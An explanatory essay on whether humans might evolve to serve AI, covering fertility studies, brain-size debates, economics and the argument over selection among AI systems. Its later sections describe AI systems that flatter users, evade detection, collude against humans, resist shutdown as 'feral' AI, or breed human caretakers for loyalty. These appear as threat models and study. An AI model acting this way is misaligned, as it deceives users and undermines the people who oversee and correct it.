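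Researchers could apply transfer entropy to records of real conversations. But the parasitic result depends heavily on the settings, because Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose weights that gave the machine almost no influence over the user. One-way learning can also be harmless, as when a biographer learns a great deal from a subject who may learn nothing in return but loses nothing. In Hu-Bolz and Stovold's original story, the harm was that the user lost the ability to cope without the machine, which transfer entropy doesn't measure. They acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data, and plan user studies to do so. The model includes neither births nor genes, so even a well-calibrated version would measure the relationship between a person and a machine without showing its effects on evolution.

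### Why falling births need not cause selection

A technology could halve the human birth rate without favouring any gene, because selection requires inherited differences in how many children people have.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 200 are strongly drawn to AI companions. Without AI, the group would have 1,000 children. The table compares three ways AI companions could reduce that number to 900.

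| Effect of AI companions | Is the attraction inherited? | Children of the 200 | Children of the other 800 | Share of children drawn to AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 10% fewer children | Yes, exactly | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| Only the 200 are affected, and have half as many | Yes, exactly | 100 | 800 | About 11% |
| Only the 200 are affected, and have half as many | No | 100 | 800 | 20% |

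The fall in births is the same in every row, but only the middle row shows evolution. In the last row, the attraction comes from circumstances the next generation also meets, such as which apps are popular at school. Real traits fall between these extremes. If children inherited only a tenth of the difference, the share would drop from 20% to about 19%.

"Equally" here has to mean by the same proportion. If every couple had one fewer child, a couple who would have had two would lose half their offspring, while a couple who would have had four would lose a quarter. Any inherited tendency towards large families would then spread faster.

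In the middle row, selection also works against the people most drawn to AI. Everyday AI use could produce willing symbionts only if those people had more children than others, perhaps because AI helped them find partners or look after a family.

### Dating apps, AI companions and births

Computers already strongly influence who meets whom. In *Disintermediating Your Friends* (2019), Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen used an American survey to estimate that about 39% of heterosexual couples who got together in 2017 had met online. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,646 people with partners in 50 countries and found that the 16% who had met online reported less satisfaction and less intense love, on average, than the rest. This correlation doesn't show that meeting online was the cause, since people who look for partners online may already differ from others.

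Matching algorithms may also be poor at predicting which people will suit each other. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel used machine learning on questionnaires from about 350 speed daters. The software could partly predict who would be popular and who would be keen on others, but not which pairs would like each other. Changing who pairs with whom can affect which combinations of genes arise in children, but that alone does not make any gene more common.

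Most of the evidence on AI companions concerns use and loneliness. *Counterfeit Connections* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 3,000 American adults, found that roughly one in five had chatted with an AI system designed to act as a romantic partner. Trying such a system is very different from giving up on human partners, and the survey cannot show whether anyone had fewer children because they used one.

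In the four-week experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and spent less time socialising. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation despite the random assignment. Loneliness may have led to heavier use.

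Studies of births have examined internet access more than AI. In *Offline Effects of Online Connecting* (2017), Guldi and Herbst compared American counties that got broadband at different times. They estimated that broadband accounted for at least 7% of the fall in the teenage birth rate between 1999 and 2007. In *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?* (2019), however, Billari, Giuntella and Stella found that access in Germany increased births among highly educated women aged 25 and over, probably by making it easier to combine work and family. They found no clear effect on less educated women.

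These designs provide better evidence of cause than comparing heavy and light users. They also show that a technology can affect groups differently, which selection requires. But a teenager who avoids a pregnancy may still have the same total number of children, only later, and differences in education are only partly genetic.

Twin studies provide some evidence that genetic differences affect people's use of online media. Ayorech, von Stumm and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized Media*, compared identical and fraternal twins among more than 8,500 British 16-year-olds. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 24% of the variation in social networking and 39% of the variation in online gaming. Use of AI companions may well be heritable too, since the traits that attract people to them, such as shyness, are partly genetic.

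Researchers would need a large genetic study of people who had grown up with AI companions and finished having children to find out whether the genes that increase companion use also affect family size. Someone who was 16 in 2025 will reach 45 in 2054, when the companions of 2025 will probably be long obsolete.

### The dispute over shrinking brains

Brooks bases his prediction of smaller brains on a historical precedent. He says human brains shrank because writing and shared knowledge reduced how much each person had to remember. Anthropologists dispute the timing and cause of the shrinkage, and some doubt that it happened.

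DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected 985 measurements of skull volume from apes, early humans and modern people, spanning ten million years. They used change-point analysis, which fits connected straight lines to data and estimates when the slope changes. Brain size began to rise quickly about 2.1 million years ago. It began to fall about 3,000 years ago, give or take roughly 2,000 years, and fell about 50 times as fast as it had once risen. At the estimated rate, brains would have lost about 11% of their volume since then.

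Such a late date would rule out several explanations, including smaller bodies and self-domestication, because human bodies began to shrink about 50,000 years ago and most proposed dates for self-domestication are earlier still. DeSilva and colleagues suggested instead that large societies let people specialise, share knowledge and make decisions as a group, so individuals could manage with smaller brains that used less energy. They studied the idea in ants, because ant societies range from simple to very complex. But a change-point analysis can only date a trend, not show what caused it, and ants process information very differently from people.

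Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the skulls were a poor test of the hypothesis. More than half dated from the final 100 years, while only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and those were from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Complex societies arose at different times in different regions, so any resulting decrease in brain size should have too. The recent group also included 165 skulls from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not lived in the complex societies that had supposedly shrunk people's brains.

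They repeated the analysis using only modern humans and averaged the skulls within each century, so that the huge recent samples would not dominate. They found no significant change around 3,000 years ago, whether they looked at the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000, and concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable".

DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, replied that averaging by century gives one unusual skull from a period with few samples as much weight as hundreds from a period with many. They listed 19 studies from the past 90 years that had found a decrease in brain size, averaging 8.5%. They also removed a disputed skull collection and added skulls from the crucial period. In the revised data, people who lived more than 11,700 years ago had an average skull volume of 1,458 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,300 for recent people.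 A larger global sample of recent skulls narrowed the gap to about 110 cubic centimetres.

The reply gives good evidence that recent skulls are smaller on average than those from the Ice Age, but weaker evidence for when the decrease happened. DeSilva and colleagues found a clear difference between skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago, but a slow decline that began much earlier would also produce that difference. They agreed that more skulls from the period would help, and that brains probably shrank at different rates in different places. Without a firm date, it is much harder to attribute the decrease to writing or complex societies and rule out other causes.

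The decrease in brain size has other plausible causes. In Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*, the anatomist Maciej Henneberg suggests that farming made physical strength less important and favoured smaller bodies that needed less food. Jeff Stibel, a co-author of the 2023 reply, points to the warmer climate, since leaner bodies and smaller organs lose heat more easily, though he also thinks shared knowledge played a significant part. Smaller bodies probably explain only part of the decrease. The 2021 paper cites an estimate that the loss of about five kilograms of body weight would account for only 22 millilitres of brain.

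A computer model does little to settle when human brains began to shrink. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, simulated brains shrank by only about 20 grams, starting about 180,000 years ago, far earlier than the skulls suggest.

Newer genetic evidence also gives little support to the idea that selection favoured smaller brains. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. After allowing for migration and chance, they found that groups of genetic variants associated with larger or smaller brains today had not become steadily more or less common. Groups of variants that today predict higher scores on intelligence tests did become more common, mostly before about 2,000 years ago.

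This result is not conclusive. The study covers one part of the world, and variants that predict brain volume in living people may not capture what mattered in the past. The study also tests only for selection, so brains could still have shrunk because of poorer diets or childhood illness. Akbari and colleagues warn that a variant linked to test scores today may have spread for a different reason, since nobody took such tests in prehistoric societies.

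Brain size can certainly change without genetic change. DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants*, examined brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Massachusetts. After adjustment for age and sex, the space inside the skull averaged 1,234 millilitres in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 in those born in the 1970s. Adjusting for height left most of the difference. DeCarli and colleagues attribute it to better conditions early in life, and four decades is far too short for selection to have produced it. The scans measured only the upper part of the skull, so the figures can't be compared directly with those from ancient skulls, but the change is roughly similar in size to the one found in those skulls.

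Even if culture did shrink human brains, it did so very slowly. A loss of 125 cubic centimetres over 3,000 years is about 4 cubic centimetres per century, while living people typically differ from the average by more than 100 cubic centimetres. If AI shrank brains at the same rate, better childhood nutrition could hide the change for centuries.

### Cultural inheritance

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), Tim Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that cultural inheritance now does more than genes to help people adapt, partly because it works faster. They think culture increasingly bypasses and weakens genetic evolution, which is a broader reason to expect little genetic change.

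Waring and Wood extended the argument in a 2025 paper in *BioScience*, which the University of Maine describes in *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*. ScienceAlert gives central heating and contact lenses as examples of inventions that solve biological problems before genes can. A short-sighted child with lenses can see as well as her classmates without any genetic change. According to Nautilus, Waring and Wood argue that survival now depends more on hospitals, schools and public health than on a person's own intelligence or genes.

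Lenses could also have a slower effect, similar to the one that shrank *Buchnera*'s genome. If short-sighted people once had fewer surviving children but no longer do, genes for short sight could become more common over many generations, and more people would need lenses. The same could happen with any ability that AI replaced, if people who lacked it used to have fewer surviving children.

Culture can also speed up genetic change. Akbari and colleagues found strong selection on hundreds of genetic variants over the past 10,000 years. Selection on traits involving immunity and inflammation grew stronger in the Bronze Age, which they suggest may be due to new diets, larger populations or closer contact with farm animals. Farming helped people get food but also created new diseases for their bodies to adapt to. Even if Waring and Wood are right that culture now accounts for most human adaptation,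 that would not mean genetic evolution has stopped.

Waring and Wood go further and argue that the change in inheritance is turning cultural groups into evolutionary individuals. According to Nautilus, they predict that people will become increasingly dependent on groups and may eventually form "superorganisms" that adapt through culture. They propose measuring how far the transition has gone by comparing how much genes and culture each contribute to people's traits and reproductive success. The difficulties McShea raised about overlapping groups apply here too, but the argument about speed does not depend on whether groups become individuals.

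That argument suggests that people could come to depend completely on AI long before their bodies changed. Suppose a country left its farming, medicine and power supply to AI for two generations, and nobody learned to do the work. If the AI then failed permanently, much of the population could die, so the dependence would be obligate in practice. But it would not be inherited genetically. The country could relearn the skills if it had enough time, surviving records and people able to teach, whereas teaching could not restore underlying abilities that a species had lost from its genes.

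## The case that machines would replace humans rather than keep them

To remain a symbiont, an organism has to supply something its partner can't get elsewhere with fewer resources. People could come to rely on AI for everything and still give it nothing in return. Hendrycks thinks advanced AI would have little use for people, and Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states that run on AI would have little use for them either. Whether they are right depends on what a human body can provide and how many resources the alternatives would require.

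### Coral and its algae

Hendrycks imagines defending against dangerous AI with a coalition of people and AI systems strong enough to stop any one system from seizing power. The AIs might collude against their human partners, so he wants them to stay bound to humans in a symbiosis. He expects this to be difficult because people have so little to offer the AIs.

Very unequal partnerships exist in nature, and coral is one example. Most reef-building corals contain photosynthetic algae. The coral gives the algae a protected place and the compounds they need, and the algae pass on as much as 90% of the organic material they make. The partnership lasts because the algae provide most of the coral's food, and corals that lose them in unusually warm water often starve. A weak partner can therefore survive on unfavorable terms if its host has no substitute for it.

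Hosts sometimes find substitutes for their symbionts, as *Monocercomonoides* did before it lost its mitochondria. The substitute can also be another organism. Cicadas normally depend on two kinds of bacteria to make nutrients missing from their diet of sap. In 2018 Matsuura and colleagues reported that several Japanese cicadas had lost one of the two, and that a fungus related to cicada parasites made the nutrients instead.

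Hendrycks expects AIs to find substitutes for people much more easily. Reciprocity works only while each side can return the other's help, which is why people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. People might at first improve a group of AIs by thinking differently from them. But once AIs surpassed people at every kind of thinking, including people would no longer improve the group's decisions.

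People could try to make themselves necessary by design. Hendrycks suggests building AIs that can't function properly unless humans are doing well, but he thinks competition might eventually remove this dependence, because AIs could work more efficiently without it. If independent AIs doubled in number each generation, dependent ones grew by 95%, and the two kinds started out equally common, only 1% of AIs would still be dependent after about 180 generations. That would take 15 years if a generation lasted a month.

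This erosion happens only if unrestricted systems are free to spread. If every system had the restriction, selection would have no difference to act on, but somebody would have to enforce the rule. Hendrycks sees the restriction as a short-term measure, useful until relations between people and AI are stable.

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, applies similar reasoning to a world in which AI keeps people comfortable but doesn't need them. It imagines two countries run by AI. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other puts less into pleasing its people and more into resources and technology. The second country grows stronger and might take over the first, and it might eventually dispense with its own people too.

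The article also describes how people might survive without serving machines as symbionts. Bacteria persisted after animals evolved, and machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so people might keep the Earth while machines mined the outer planets.

### Governments that needed soldiers and taxpayers

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues from the premise that institutions have served people partly because they could not function without them. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that relies on conscripts has to consider whether they will obey. These reasons weaken as machines take over the work, even if no official wishes people any harm.

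David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, applied this idea to democracy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He argues that democracy spread through competition rather than moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built richer economies and better armies.

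Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Even if oil does hinder democracy, several oil-rich monarchies spend lavishly on their citizens. Governments may therefore keep supporting people whose labour they don't need, though every such government has still needed some people to run the police and the oilfields.

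*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment and points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But chip factories and power grids still need skilled people. If human institutions decayed before machines could run those industries, AI progress might stall, and machines would need people for longer than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

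### The body as a power source

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, an average of 97 watts. Nearly all of this leaves the body as heat. Heat is hard to turn into electricity unless its source is much hotter than the surroundings. With skin at 34°C in a room at 20°C, even a perfect engine could convert less than 5% of the body's heat, or about 4 watts. A power station that burned the same food at 30% efficiency would yield about 29 watts.

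Pedalling a generator works better than collecting body heat, but it is still less efficient than a power station. Muscles turn only about a fifth to a quarter of the food energy they use into motion, so a person pedalling at 100 watts needs an extra 400 to 500 watts of food energy. Using sunlight directly would be more efficient still, because crops typically store around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, whereas ordinary solar panels convert about 20% into electricity.

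The energy people could supply is also small by the standards of AI, and breeding could not make them a good fuel. One Nvidia H100, a chip for AI computing released in 2022, can draw 700 watts, roughly the power that seven people get from all their food.

### Human hands

Human hands are a more promising reason for machines to keep people, because robots are still clumsy with many everyday objects. But robots are catching up quickly in factories. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that controls robots. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car required, with a 96% success rate.

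UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. That could leave some work for people. If a robot handled 1,000 parts in a shift and got 4% of them wrong, a person would have 40 mistakes to correct. At a minute each, one worker could look after 12 robots in eight hours, so the factory would still need people, but far fewer.

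Robots do much worse at housework. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which nine general-purpose AI models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then faced unfamiliar scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine could steer around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in total. Gripping was the main difficulty, and when a model did move a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms.

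These models' progress in robotics is more striking because they were not built mainly for it. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, briefly ranked ahead of specialised systems at the top of a robot-control benchmark. The model could paint a recognisable Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, but had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Researchers disagree about whether such models will replace specialised ones or remain too slow.

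*Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that pays people to wear a camera while they work. Robotics companies buy the footage because robots can't learn how hands move from the internet. These people are serving machines, but the better they do it, the sooner robots can do manual work without them.

### AI agents as employers

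AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people for physical work. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 with the slogan "Robots need your body". The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some of the first offers, including $100 for holding a sign in a crowded place and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find "fascinating or confusing". RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

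Far fewer jobs are on offer. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected the site's public listings on 31 May 2026 and found 779 that advertised a task, including one from a rival site. Labels identified the poster as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72. Just under half of the tasks required physical action, and more than half of the listings had already been cancelled. The labels don't show who was in charge, since a person may have directed an agent or an agent may have used a person's account.

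Of the jobs labelled as coming from agents, 75% involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled as coming from humans. One would expect this if agents hired people mainly for what software can't do. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for further study.

The publicity can also mislead. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, describes a person in Budapest who earned $70 for standing for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. The employer was a human artist who wanted to see how the site worked. On the website of its investor Y Combinator, the company describes more practical uses, such as collecting data for robotics firms and running a laundromat under AI management. The laundromat fits the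 test results, since AI can now manage one much more easily than it can load the machines.

Even if this market grew a thousandfold, selection would have little variation to act on, because almost any healthy adult can hold a sign or collect a parcel.

### Brain cells on a chip

Human nerve cells can already do simple computing outside the body. In a 2022 experiment led by Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs, researchers grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game *Pong*. Electrical pulses indicated where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Within five minutes the cultures were sustaining longer rallies than at first, though they still played badly.

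In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a box containing about 800,000 human neurons and equipment to keep them alive for up to six months. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to clumps of about 10,000 neurons each. Researchers mainly use these devices to study how neurons learn and respond to drugs. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 100,000 times as many as a CL1.

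Living neurons appeal to computer builders mainly because they use little energy. A whole human brain runs on about 20 watts. Current devices that compute with neurons are nowhere near that efficient. By Cortical Labs' figures, a rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, so each unit uses more power than a human brain.

Even if living neurons became valuable to AI, machines would not need living people, because laboratories can turn one donor's blood or skin cells into stem cells, multiply them and grow neurons from them. Selection would then favour cell lines that grew well in a dish, much as it favours dog tumours that spread between animals. Human cells could become symbionts of machines without any change in the human population.

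### Humans as a backup

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody suggests that a superintelligent AI might keep humans as caretakers even if machines outperformed them. A severe solar flare or electromagnetic pulse could disable computers and robots together while leaving human brains largely unaffected, and people could then improvise repairs. They would have a strong motive to do so because the AI would supply their food, comfort and security.

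The AI in the essay would keep only a small population, which would use fewer resources and be easier to watch. It would control reproduction, perhaps by allowing people to have children as a reward for loyal service. It would prefer conditioning to genetic engineering, because people engineered for obedience might lose the ability to improvise in an emergency.

The essay doesn't discuss how the reward scheme could change the caretakers genetically. If loyalty were partly heritable, giving loyal people more children would breed for it, as Belyaev bred foxes for tameness. The caretakers might gradually become more obedient and less resourceful, which the AI was trying to avoid. Disasters would show who was good at repairs, but they would be too rare to correct this trend.

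A very small population would also evolve partly by chance. Among 500 breeding adults, selection has little effect on a gene that changes the number of surviving children by less than about 0.1%. Harmful mutations could therefore spread, as they have in *Buchnera*. According to the essay, accumulated mutations could change human behaviour in ways the AI had not planned for.

It also admits that a disaster might lead people to question the AI's authority. The AI would need its caretakers most when it was least able to control them. The Third Men were in this position when they realised they could cut the Great Brains' power cables. The writer A. Nobody considers the whole scenario unlikely, because an AI could probably build better backups and might not tolerate even a small risk of revolt.

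### Comparative advantage

Economists usually cite comparative advantage in reply to the claim that people would have nothing to offer. The theory, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on how much each gives up to do a particular job.

Suppose a machine can design 100 parts or repair 10 pumps in an hour, while a person can design one part or repair one pump. The machine gives up ten designs for each pump it repairs, while the person gives up only one. If the person repairs a pump in exchange for five designs, the machine's owner ends up with five more designs than without the trade, and the person with four more.

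The theory doesn't guarantee that the person can earn a living. The machine could repair the pump in six minutes, so nobody would pay the person more for the repair than six minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If it falls to $1 an hour, the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. Both sides still benefit from trade at that wage, but the wage won't cover food and rent. Machines might also push up the price of land and energy by competing for them.

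The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that computing power would remain scarce relative to demand for it, so machine time would stay expensive and wages could stay high. He acknowledged that the argument might fail if AI competed with people for energy.

The cost of robot control can fall quickly. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. At first it succeeded in five of ten attempts, at an average AI processing cost of $164.34 per attempt. After researchers improved the control software without changing the AI model, it succeeded every time at an average cost of $12.72. A person can do the same job in a few seconds, so human hands are still far cheaper, but their cost advantage on this task shrank about thirteenfold.

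### What happened to working horses

Horses kept working through much of the Industrial Revolution because railways increased demand for short journeys to and from stations. Engines small enough to work in a field finally replaced them. The table shows rounded official counts of horses, mules and tractors on American farms.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 million | 0.2 million |
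| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 4.7 million |

The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), points out that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept working, but it eventually became too low to pay for their feed. In the 1910s, horses and mules ate the produce of about a quarter of America's harvested cropland, and farmers who bought tractors could use that land for something else.

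Replacement also reversed some effects of earlier selection. Farmers had bred heavy horses for pulling power, and these breeds declined sharply once that power lost its value. In 1966 breeders of the Suffolk Punch, an English plough horse, registered only nine foals. Most horses in rich countries now belong to people who enjoy riding or racing them, so horses have survived because humans like them.

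People differ from horses in ways that could protect them. Many own land and shares, and could live on rent and dividends if wages collapsed, as long as states continued to enforce their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would do so indefinitely once they no longer needed people. People also decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas horse numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding them. Humans might therefore survive alongside machines that had no use for them, but there would then be no selection for serving the machines.

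### How long usefulness would have to last

Suppose machines needed human hands for a particular kind of work, and that 40% of the variation in talent for it was genetic. Suppose also that people whose talent was one standard deviation above average, which puts them ahead of about 84% of the population, had 5% more children than average. Average talent would then rise by about 0.02 standard deviations per generation, so a rise of one standard deviation would take 50 generations, or about 1,400 years.

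If the same people had 50% more children, which would be extraordinarily strong selection, the change would still take about 140 years. American farms replaced most of their horses in 40 years. If machines replaced human hands as quickly, the weaker selection would raise average talent by only about 0.03 standard deviations in that time, equivalent to about two millimetres of height.

The work people do would also have to stay much the same throughout. Now that robots can sort car parts but not load a dishwasher, the jobs left for people differ from those of five years ago, and a talent for sorting is already less valuable.

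The timing is even less plausible because, for people to evolve into its servants, an AI would have to remain powerful enough to shape human reproduction but unable to replace human bodies, probably for centuries. The caretaker essay comes closest to explaining how that could happen, because the danger it relies on, solar flares damaging electronics, will still exist in a thousand years.

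## Who controls the selection of AI systems?

Farmers have bred sheep for wool for thousands of years because people have kept wanting wool. AI systems could shape people in a similar way only if something kept favouring the systems that got the most out of people, regardless of what those people wanted. Engineers could give AI systems that aim, or selection among the systems could produce it. But if people choose the systems that serve them best, AI adapts to people. The biologists and philosophers who have debated this since 2023 agree that AI can evolve, but disagree about who or what does the selecting.

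### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is selfish in this sense because it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

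Hendrycks then argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three requirements. They will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things, and because a group of different models usually makes fewer mistakes than any one of them. They will resemble their predecessors, because developers modify old models, train new ones on the output of old ones, or at least reuse designs and data. And some will spread more than others. Hendrycks gives the example of Google's Chrome, which drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same underlying technology, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product without Chrome reproducing in any ordinary sense.

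Competition between developers decides which traits spread. A company that lets AI make decisions with little checking saves money, and its rivals have to follow or lose business. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first must refuse, so it will tend to win. He thinks competition has already made AI harder to control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and performed better, but nobody fully understands how they work.

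He predicts several traits from this. An AI that only seems useful can sell as well as one that is useful, so flattery should spread. An owner will probably keep a system that runs much of the office over one that is easy to switch off. Charming systems should last longer because their users become attached to them and protest their removal.

Hendrycks argues that developers have little real choice about which AI systems to keep if they must keep whichever model is most competitive. This is his answer to the objection that the selection is artificial because people make the decisions.

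### A trait that developers try to remove

Hendrycks bases his general case on the Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in the early 1970s. It describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next, and makes no mention of genes:

change in the average = covariance between the trait and relative fitness + average change between parent and offspring

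Relative fitness is an individual's number of successors divided by the population average. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures how much successors differ from their parents in that trait, weighting each parent by its number of successors.

Suppose half of all AI assistants flatter their users, and a flattering assistant has 1.2 successors for every one that a plain-spoken assistant has. The first term alone would raise the share of flatterers from 50% to about 55% in one generation. Developers can work against this through the second term, by retraining some of the flatterers' successors not to flatter. If they retrain one in twenty each generation, flattery still spreads until 70% of assistants flatter. If they retrain one in ten, the share falls, but only to 40%. To eliminate flattery, they would have to retrain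 more than one in six.

Humans can therefore exert control over AI systems while selection favors a trait they don't want, and the outcome depends on whether the control or the selection is stronger. Showing that AI meets Lewontin's requirements does not establish which is stronger.

### More and less Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the three requirements, but point out that dog breeding does too. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense, which includes deliberate breeding, to argue that it applies to AI, but he predicts selfishness from what happens when selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent is choosing.

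They place AI in what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space. Each scale measures one way a process can resemble textbook natural selection. One scale measures how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is whether small changes in design produce small changes in success, so that a population can improve step by step. A third is whether individuals succeed because of their own features or by luck. A process can score high on some scales and low on others. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves but produce no new variants.

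Boudry and Friederich add a scale for how much intelligent agents direct the process. The table shows where four cases fall on this scale, along with their sources of variation and inheritance.

| | Wild wolves | Bred dogs | Commercial AI models | AI that copies itself unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What decides which ones reproduce? | Survival and mating | Breeders | Developers and customers | Success at persisting and spreading |
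| Where do new variants come from? | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same | Engineers, increasingly with AI's help | Copying errors or the AI's own redesigns |
| Where do traits come from? | Two parents | Two parents | Earlier models, including rivals' | The system it copied, and perhaps other software |

Which traits spread depends on whether people direct the selection. A trait spreads in the wild if it helps its bearers leave descendants, so animals that fight for food and territory often do well. Dog breeders instead select for traits they like. They have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich explain a cocker spaniel's floppy ears by saying that people like them. They think it adds nothing to this simpler explanation to say that the dog's genes manipulate people by giving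 it floppy ears.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Like fighting dogs, those systems would count as domesticated because people would control their reproduction.

They point to air travel, where airlines compete on safety because passengers avoid those that seem dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. This is a fair answer to the idea that competition always makes products more dangerous. But customers can reward safety only when they can recognise harm. Plane crashes are widely reported, whereas someone who takes flattering advice may never find out that it was bad.

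Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI differs from aircraft in two respects. It has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its engineers don't fully understand what they have built. They reply that plant breeders' selection was not blind, even though the breeders worked for centuries without knowing about genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

Boudry and Friederich's main concession concerns AI that escapes human control of its reproduction, which they call "going feral". They expect that if such systems copied themselves and competed for computing power and money over many generations, the systems would evolve drives for survival and dominance and would resist being switched off. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger.

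They add that highly intelligent AI might plan its own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. That is little comfort to anyone worried about humans becoming servants, because a machine that redesigned itself for its own purposes could use people just as well as one whose purposes had evolved.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The most detailed warning about feral AI comes from the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels, and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major transitions. Their article appeared in *PNAS* in April 2026. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, AI is evolvable if its "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution. A piece of code or a training method could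 therefore evolve, as well as a whole model.

They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. This closely matches Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

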